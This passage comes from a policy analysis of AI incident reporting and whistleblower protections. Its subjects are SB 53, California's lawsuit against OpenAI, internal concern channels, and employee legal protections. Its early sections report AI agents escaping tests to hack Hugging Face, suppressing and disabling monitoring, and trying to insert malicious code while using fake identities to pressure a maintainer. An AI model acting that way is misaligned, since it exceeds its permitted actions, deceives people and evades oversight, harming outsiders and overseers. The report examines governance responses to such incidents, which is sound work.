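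Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. In a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". In August, even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

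At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out because reports are confidential. The absence of public reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened, that companies are filing confidentially, or that they are not filing.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which deals with dangers to a community as a whole. Neither law requires 50 deaths or a loss of $1 billion.

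Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, it suggests that a voluntary system can leave out about two-thirds of such incidents. The gap does not show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the law rarely requires companies to report an incident that hurts nobody.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes California's complaint, which describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified,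 and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The court could instead count every misleading statement or misled customer, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order changing how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

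One item in the complaint could be more relevant to SB 53 than the attack itself. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and the state would have to ask whether they had used deception and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

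Other states have also taken an interest. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand for information. It says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which could mislead readers because the agents escaped from a test and were not a product in use by customers.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

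The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, had a similar failure. On 28 July, while running a cybersecurity challenge on several models, it discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

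The agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute had made its findings public by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) described them. That was at most nine days after the discovery, about as long as OpenAI took to disclose the Hugging Face attack after it ended. The institute was admitting its own failure as well as Anthropic's, since it had run the test with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards.

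Anthropic had already been investigating four other incidents, all in tests run by one outside partner. Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given Claude access. Anthropic left the UK incident out of its assessment of those four and promised to assess it separately.

A model that believes it is in a simulation has a partial excuse, because it would not expect to hurt anybody, so it matters what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer. It is hard to explain why the model invented identities to pressure the maintainer unless it expected a person to read the messages, but it could still have thought that person was part of the exercise.

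SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model was deceiving a stranger rather than its developer. The duty to report also belongs to the developer, which may not know about a test run elsewhere until the tester tells it. If the institute had not told Anthropic, Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose.

### From detection to review inside a developer

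SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The fine makes the company's written commitments enforceable, but it may also encourage companies to commit to little.

A developer can report an incident only if somebody notices it. Johnson describes testimony to Congress, by METR and similar groups, that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. This monitoring is fragile if agents can switch it off. A company can also search old records. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. OpenAI has promised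 additional monitoring since July.

Next, staff must decide how serious the event is. The companies' frameworks help only a little because they mostly rate what a model can do rather than what it has done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" and ties each level to safeguards. A model can have the same rating before and after it attacks a company, so staff can't use the rating to decide whom to call right away. OpenAI now says it has worked on a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals, which is closer to what an incident team needs.

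Containment means stopping the agents, cutting their access to the internet and cancelling any passwords they have taken. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but METR could not establish why, so it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately halted the attack. The company has since promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Both reduce the chance of another escape, but neither includes a time limit for shutting the agents down if one happens.

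Companies have also made promises about reporting to governments. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says the company aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. A model's capabilities trigger both promises, so neither clearly covers an attack by a model whose risks the company considers under control.

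The last step is a review of what went wrong. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones to find the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least check it, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains. The EU code already requires signatories to analyse root causes in their reports to the AI Office. No American law requires an independent analysis, and OpenAI chose both its investigators and the questions they could ask.

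Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its published commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so in September and complained that OpenAI had released new models without publishing the loss-of-control risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, this could be a clearer violation of SB 53 than anything that happened at Hugging Face, because it doesn't depend on the definition of an incident.

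### Whether the people harmed have a right to be told

SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the victim of an incident. Its 24-hour rule requires the developer to warn an "authority", such as the police, who may or may not pass the warning on. The EU code requires a signatory to identify the victim or affected group in its report, but the report goes to the AI Office. A company could comply with either regime without contacting the business its model had attacked.

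Laws on data breaches fill only part of the gap. In California, a business must generally tell the state's residents within 30 days of discovering a breach if an intruder has acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them. The EU's data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator of most breaches, and requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Legislators reasonably assumed that the intruder would be a criminal who would not report the breach, so both duties fall on whoever held the data. After the July attack, that was Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

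The maintainer in the UK case has even less protection. Agents that submit bad code and argue for it under false names may not touch anyone's personal data, so breach laws might not apply. But the maintainer urgently needs to know, because other people may install the code.

An outsider could argue in court that the developer had a duty to warn under ordinary negligence law. That argument is stronger for the Hugging Face attack than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI itself ran the agents that carried out the attack. But the victim needs to know whose model was responsible to bring such a claim or file a useful report with California's emergency office. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the incident before then.

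## Channels inside the companies for employees who disagree

A tester who wants to warn the owner of a hacked website, or a reviewer who wants to call the police about a user, usually has to persuade a manager first. If the manager refuses, the employee can turn to an internal channel, such as a hotline or a designated official who hears unresolved concerns. Outsiders knew little about these channels at AI companies before 2024. That year, a dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign led several companies to change their rules.

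### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces how the terms became public. It is a case history by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns.

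Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 without signing the company's exit agreement. In May he disclosed that the equity he had given up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. Within days *Vox* published the agreement's terms, and OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. The company also dropped the clause barring criticism of it from the standard agreement and said it would release former employees from that clause, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

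On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. The group asked AI companies to create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks.

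CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes the insiders as writing, "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." An employee who wants the company to report a dangerous user to the police has the same problem, because the company often breaks no law by staying silent.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were new; OpenAI had opened the hotline in April and set up the committee in late May.

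Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 it said it had been removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, and Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. AIWI had been campaigning for companies to publish these policies. One of them, unnamed in The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to the article.

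### The parts of a channel and how they fail

OpenAI's (2026) *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. A footnote tells contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A refused referral would usually meet that exception, but a contractor may not know the exception exists. The policy's general definition of who is covered leaves out former employees, whom OpenAI includes only where EU law requires it.

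The channel must also cover the employee's particular concern. OpenAI accepts any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, as AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished rules.

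Anonymity protects someone who reports a widespread practice better than someone who disputes a single case. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025. A manager who received an anonymous complaint about the decision in that case would have had about 12 possible sources, and fewer after ruling out those who had agreed with it.

Who receives a report matters most when that person made the decision in dispute. OpenAI once routed concerns through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out this conflict of interest. OpenAI has since put its Compliance team in charge, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls that team's independence from lawyers and executives ambiguous.

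Anthropic sends employees' reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the report is about that officer. This wouldn't help an employee who objected to a decision the two had made together. Meta is developing a procedure under which its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk would ultimately receive reports about catastrophic risks, but either of them might have approved the release that worries the employee.

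If a company sets no deadline for responding to an employee's concern, whoever receives it can avoid deciding by waiting. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, and promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended. If the company doesn't say then whether anyone called the police, the employee can't judge whether to take the matter further.

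An employee who disagrees with senior executives may need to reach the board. OpenAI's Compliance team can pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives the employee no right to insist on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, gives OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. OpenAI may have received full marks because it told the institute in a survey that board members are among the people who can receive reports.

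Protection from retaliation is hard to enforce because a manager can delay it. OpenAI prohibits obvious punishments such as dismissal and subtler ones such as isolating a colleague. For certain types of concern, it may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, which would be more likely to include the next pay review. It found this at none of the nine companies it graded.

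AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but LawAI notes that only a select group of employees can use it to report catastrophic risks.

### What the companies have published

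OpenAI is the only company in the table with a full public policy. Microsoft isn't in the table because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it, although the institute says it publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. "None found" means the institute gave a zero, which it also does when a company has provided no information.

| Company | What is public | What staff can report | Who handles a report | Deadline for safety concerns | Appeal |
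|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct; AI safety concerns, including harm to third parties | Compliance | None | None found |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Breaches of that framework; other misconduct under internal rules | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | None found | None found |
| Google, including DeepMind | Code of Conduct | Breaches of the code; AI safety concerns | Several contacts named in the code | Partial | Partial |
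| Meta | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | Breaches of law or company policy; AI safety concerns | Compliance or legal department | None found | None found |
| xAI | No policy | Imminent threats to public safety, among other subjects | A designated official | None found | None found |

Much of what outsiders know about the channels at Google, Meta and xAI comes from the companies' answers to Future of Life Institute surveys, which employees can't rely on as they could on a published rule. When the institute asked xAI in 2025 why its policy was private, the company replied that it "only applies to xAI employees" (*Survey Responses*, 2025). But the people outside the company whom an employee might be trying to protect also have an interest in knowing whether the channel works.

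### Whether staff can challenge a refusal to call the police

No company's published rules appear to list a refusal to refer a user to the police as something staff can report. OpenAI's policy comes closest, because it covers harm to third parties and gives "insufficient mitigations for known misuse" as an example of a safety concern. A reviewer could reasonably argue that banning a dangerous user without telling the police is an insufficient mitigation.

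In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said their policies cover credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a specific rule. A refused referral could fit that description. But the survey's only example was losing control of a model, so the companies may not have been thinking about dangerous users when they answered.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes another channel that may suit these cases better, an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. An employee could presumably use it to report a user who is planning a shooting. It is less clear whether the employee could use it again after a manager had decided not to call the police.

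A refused referral is also unlikely to breach a company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes these frameworks as policies for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled biological weapons. A channel that covers only breaches of the framework would therefore let a tester report that the company skipped a required evaluation, but would not help a reviewer who objects when it ignores a man's threats against his ex-wife.

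### Independent ratings of the policies

The Future of Life Institute rates whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria in five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, quality control, and provisions specific to AI. It took most of the criteria from the EU's whistleblowing directive and from international guidelines, including the standard ISO 37002. A policy can earn up to ten points on each criterion, and its overall score is the average of its five group scores.

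| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored the ISO 37002 standard at 8.35. A year later, the companies still scored well below that.

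The Future of Life Institute's scores are too rough to rank the top three companies. Google told the institute in 2026 that its policy had not changed since the previous year, yet several of its marks changed a lot. Its mark for anonymous two-way communication fell from ten in the winter edition, *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), to zero, and its mark for a right of appeal rose from zero to five. If Google's answer was accurate, the institute must have judged the same policy differently, so it is unclear what right of appeal, if any, Google offers.

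OpenAI also scored zero in 2026 for anonymous two-way communication, although under its policy Compliance can communicate with people who use its Integrity Line while keeping them anonymous. Full marks for this would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. But the institute gave OpenAI full marks for deadlines that the policy sets only for misconduct, not for AI safety concerns. Zeros for those deadlines would lower the published score to about 4.6.

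A company with a decent policy can also have a bad culture. Meta's score more than doubled between the two latest editions, but according to the institute's report, the company's treatment of critics undermines its policy. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A Meta employee deciding whether to report a danger may take more notice of that ruling than of the company's marks for anonymity.

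AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy separately, using the EU directive and principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. After reviewing the three-page version from 2024, it made 13 recommendations. It preliminarily found that OpenAI's 13-page version from 2026 significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the 2026 version the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company, but still found no route of appeal and no information about how OpenAI measures whether the channel works.

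Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on how well they would control serious risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

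The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and combining the best practices would give 75 percent. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision on important steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them. An employee can't easily appeal a decision without knowing who made it. The study measures only what companies have written down, so a company may have better arrangements than its framework describes.

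### How often staff use the channels and what happens

The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring how effective their channels are. AIWI reports that Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and has informally given METR some information about how staff use the channel. Regularly published statistics would be more useful because they could show how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a different decision, how long this took, and whether the employees who raised them were still at the company a year later.

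The number of reports would be hard to interpret without those details. A channel may receive no complaints because the company has no serious disputes, or because employees don't trust the channel. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies.

Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggest that distrust of internal channels can be reasonable. AIWI cites data showing that 75 percent of people in successful SEC whistleblowing cases in 2021 had first reported internally, and that the same was true of people in 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same population, employees who first reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't: (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3.

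The figures don't describe the same population, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some of the gap also exists because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know has complained. AIWI nevertheless advises staff to speak to an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. That is sensible for a tester with a month to spare, but a reviewer who thinks a user will attack someone tonight may not have time to find a lawyer.

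### Appealing the June 2025 decision under today's rules

If the January 2026 policy had applied, an OpenAI employee who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user and had already failed to persuade her managers could have gone to Compliance or used the Integrity Line.

Her route would depend on how she described the problem. OpenAI now says publicly that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. If investigators had found such a risk and a manager had blocked the referral, she could report a breach of company policy, which counts as misconduct. She would then get a formal investigation, an acknowledgement within about two business days and an update within 30 days. But if the managers had decided that the threat wasn't imminent or credible, as OpenAI says its reviewers did, she would be disagreeing with their judgement, and the policy would probably treat that as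 an AI safety concern.

Compliance would then consult experts and ask whether "the right decision makers" had made the decision with sufficient information. On the known facts, it could easily conclude that they had, because about a dozen people had discussed the messages and senior managers had made the decision. Compliance could close the case without forming its own view of whether the user was dangerous. Under the policy, employees should also consider whether a decision they dislike was "grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate", and the June decision had followed a debate.

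Her best argument would be that the managers had too little information. According to the lawsuits, the user had told ChatGPT about violent thoughts that spring, before the messages that led to the ban. If reviewers had missed that conversation, Compliance could send the case back for a decision that took it into account. It could also escalate the case to the board's committee or to senior leadership, though senior leadership might be the people she disagreed with.

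OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers without asking permission. That independence would be of limited use to the reviewer, because under OpenAI's policy its process for safety concerns is not a formal investigation.

An employee could also go outside the internal process at any point. In its policy, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who report in good faith to an outside authority, including law enforcement, and doesn't require them to tell the company first. But the policy also lists mishandling user data and disclosing confidential information without authorisation as misconduct, and it doesn't explain how much of a user's conversation an employee could give the police.

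An appeal could still have worked in this case even if it had taken 30 days, because it would have ended in July 2025, about seven months before the attack. The more serious weakness is that Compliance would review how the managers reached their decision, when the reviewer wanted someone to reconsider whether the decision was right.

### What an appeal would need when a threat is imminent

Other cases leave much less time. State police received the Brazilian farmer's case four days before the date by which, they say, he planned to kill his son. In Florida, about 20 hours passed between a woman's threat to attack a sheriff's office and her message about a new gun. A reviewer who filed a report at OpenAI on a Friday evening might wait until Tuesday for an acknowledgement, even through the faster misconduct route.

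A company could set a four-hour time limit for disputed threats when a reviewer believes an attack may happen within days, and a 24-hour limit for other disputed threats. The longer limit would match the deadline SB 53 sets for the most urgent incident reports. Either limit would require someone to be on call at night and on weekends.

The person who reviews the appeal should be trained in threat assessment, and should neither have taken part in the original decision nor report to anyone who did. They would need to see the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and any other accounts the company had linked to the user. They should judge whether the case meets the referral threshold before learning what the managers decided. An appeal that only checked whether the right people had attended the meeting would repeat the weakness in OpenAI's current process.

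Any employee or contractor who has read the conversation should be able to appeal under their own name. An anonymous appeal would offer little protection because so few people know about the case, and asking follow-up questions through a hotline could take hours. The company could instead keep the name from the managers whose decision is being appealed, and have someone outside their team check for retaliation over the following year.

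The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an appeal in time. Reporting the user automatically would stop managers from blocking a report by not responding, but it could also send the police to someone who was only writing fiction, because a call was missed. A reasonable compromise would be to report the user automatically only if two trained reviewers had independently found the threat credible and imminent. Other unanswered appeals would go to a second person on call.

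The person hearing the appeal should give the employee written reasons for the decision, so the employee can judge whether to go further. Company lawyers may resist this because a victim's family could later use the document in court. But without a record, the board couldn't check whether the appeals were working, and nobody could easily find old cases worth reviewing after the company changed its threshold.

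Such a system needn't be expensive or greatly increase the number of referrals. Suppose a company escalates 1,000 cases in a quarter and refers 200 of them to the police. If staff appeal 5 percent of the 800 refusals, the company has 40 appeals to hear, about three a week. At two hours each, they would take 80 hours of work, plus the cost of keeping someone on call. If 25 percent of the appeals succeeded, the company would make ten more referrals, an increase of 5 percent. In each of those cases, someone who had read the messages would have been worried enough to challenge a manager.

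## Legal protection for employees who report outside

An employee whose internal appeal fails can still take the concern outside the company. OpenAI promises in its policy not to punish staff who report outside in good faith, but a court may not enforce a promise in a company policy. Whether an employee can safely call the police depends mostly on legislation, and protection varies with the employee's job, the kind of danger and who receives the report.

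Suppose a reviewer in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer and reads messages from a user abroad. She becomes convinced that he will attack a school. Her managers disagree, so she calls the police and repeats what he wrote. A week later the company fires her.

### What SB 53 gives a covered employee

California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or from using a contract to prevent one. The employee is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can report it, as LawAI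 points out.

An employee can report to the recipients that the statute names, such as the attorney general or a federal authority, or call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LawAI therefore seems to go too far in saying that California's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements.

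SB 53 also sets deadlines for the anonymous internal channel that large developers must run. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it takes in response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Monthly updates are frequent enough for a dispute over a skipped safety test, but too slow for an employee who expects an attack within days.

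An employee can use this channel if she reports in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI observes that someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the statute if her identity leaked.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

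The burden of proof can decide a case when both sides have a plausible story. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal in January 2026 of a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the accusation. SB 53 might not have covered her, because the concerns she had raised were about child safety.

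A judge can block a punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53.

### The reviewer's position in California

SB 53 probably doesn't protect the reviewer. She may well be a covered employee, because LawAI thinks the term likely includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety. But an attack by a user, like the warehouse shooting in the earlier example, isn't one of the law's catastrophic risks. The San Francisco police also aren't on the law's list of recipients for reports, although the FBI qualifies as a federal authority.

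California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more promising because it protects reports to the police. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeals court held that the law also protects reports of lawbreaking by people other than the employer, such as contractors and fellow employees. The same reasoning could extend to reports about a user.

She must reasonably believe somebody has broken a state or federal law, which is hard to establish here. Thinking about a crime, or planning one alone, often isn't illegal. Making a criminal threat is illegal, but California's offence generally requires the threat to put its target in fear, and this one has so far reached only a chatbot and a few employees. The user may also have broken only the law of his own country, which section 1102.5 doesn't mention. She would have a stronger case if he had also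 asked the chatbot to help him smuggle a rifle out of the United States.

The employee could argue that the company itself broke California's Unfair Competition Law by deceiving the public. She could do so if the company had publicly promised, as OpenAI has, to notify the police of imminent and credible risks, but its managers refused to report a user whom its own investigators had judged to pose one. The argument fails if the managers honestly thought the threat wasn't credible.

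She might also sue for wrongful dismissal. Since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's courts have allowed employees to claim damages when an employer fires them for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy grounded in a source such as a statute or the constitution. A judge might well find a policy that favours warning the police about a school attack, but the employee would learn the outcome only after losing her job and paying for a lawyer.

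### Whether she may pass on private chats

The reviewer's contract almost certainly forbids her to share users' conversations. California overrides such a clause where it would stop an employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, and SB 53 does the same for the disclosures it covers. If neither law protects her call, neither excuses her from the contract. A company might still hesitate to sue someone for trying to save schoolchildren, and a judge might refuse to enforce the clause on public policy grounds.

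Trade secret law is less of an obstacle to reporting outside. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A user's threats are unlikely to be the company's trade secret, but the criteria the company uses to detect them might be, so an employee would be wise to leave those criteria out of the report.

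Privacy law is harder to apply. The Stored Communications Act may not cover chatbots at all, as Judge Corley's sealing order suggested. If it does, its emergency exception depends on what the *provider* believes in good faith. If the company has decided that there is no emergency but an employee thinks there is one, a court would have to decide whose belief counts.

The exception also covers only American authorities, so it wouldn't cover a call to the police near the school, even though that would be the fastest way to warn them. The FBI is legally safer because it's a governmental entity under the Stored Communications Act, a federal authority under SB 53 and a law enforcement agency under section 1102.5. It can alert the other country, as it did with the Brazilian farmer, though that takes time. The reviewer can also reduce her risk by giving officers only what they need to identify the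 user and letting them make an emergency request to the company for the rest.

### The same call under European and Canadian law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group than California does. It covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI regrets that California's SB 53 leaves out relatives, since both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. The directive also shields whistleblowers from liability for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law.

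The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law only in the areas it lists. The AI Act added its own rules to that list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for people who work with AI model providers to report suspected violations anonymously. They can report in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

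A developer doesn't break the AI Act by declining to report a dangerous user, so the AI Office's tool wouldn't help the reviewer. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is more relevant, because it requires hosting services to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life. If the user lives in Germany and the company suspects such a crime, failing to report it could be a violation. The reviewer would still have to show that the directive covers that violation and that a European law protects someone whose job is in San Francisco.

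A colleague doing the same work in Dublin would be better protected, because Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act goes beyond the EU whistleblowing directive and can cover reports of a danger to any individual's health or safety. A worker who reports outside the company must meet further conditions, which depend on who receives the report.

Canadian law would give the reviewer little help even if she worked in Vancouver. Section 425.1 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for an employer to retaliate against an employee who gives law enforcement information about an offence. The section covers only offences by the employer or its own people, so it doesn't protect an employee who reports a user. Most other Canadian whistleblower statutes cover only the public sector, but Saskatchewan's employment law protects workers in private companies who tell a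 lawful authority about an activity that is "likely to result in an offence". That wording could include an attack nobody has yet carried out.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, six US senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) to protect AI employees nationwide. The bill would cover current and former employees who report a violation of the law or a failure to respond to a serious AI danger to the public or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

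The bill suits the reviewer's case unusually well because she is complaining about a failure to respond. She would still have to persuade a court that the danger comes from AI and not just from a man who uses it, which would be much easier if the chatbot had helped him choose a weapon or a time. The sponsors describe disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, so the FBI would again be a safer recipient than the local police.

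Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. A press release from Senator Chuck Grassley, carried by Capitol Releases, lists reinstatement, back pay and damages among the remedies. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

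Congress has not enacted any of this. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, shows it still in the committee that received it on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, noted that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the amendment could become law quickly if the final text includes it.

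A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it overrode SB 53's reporting rules, Californian employees could hardly claim protection for reporting breaches of them.

### If she is a contractor, or calls a journalist

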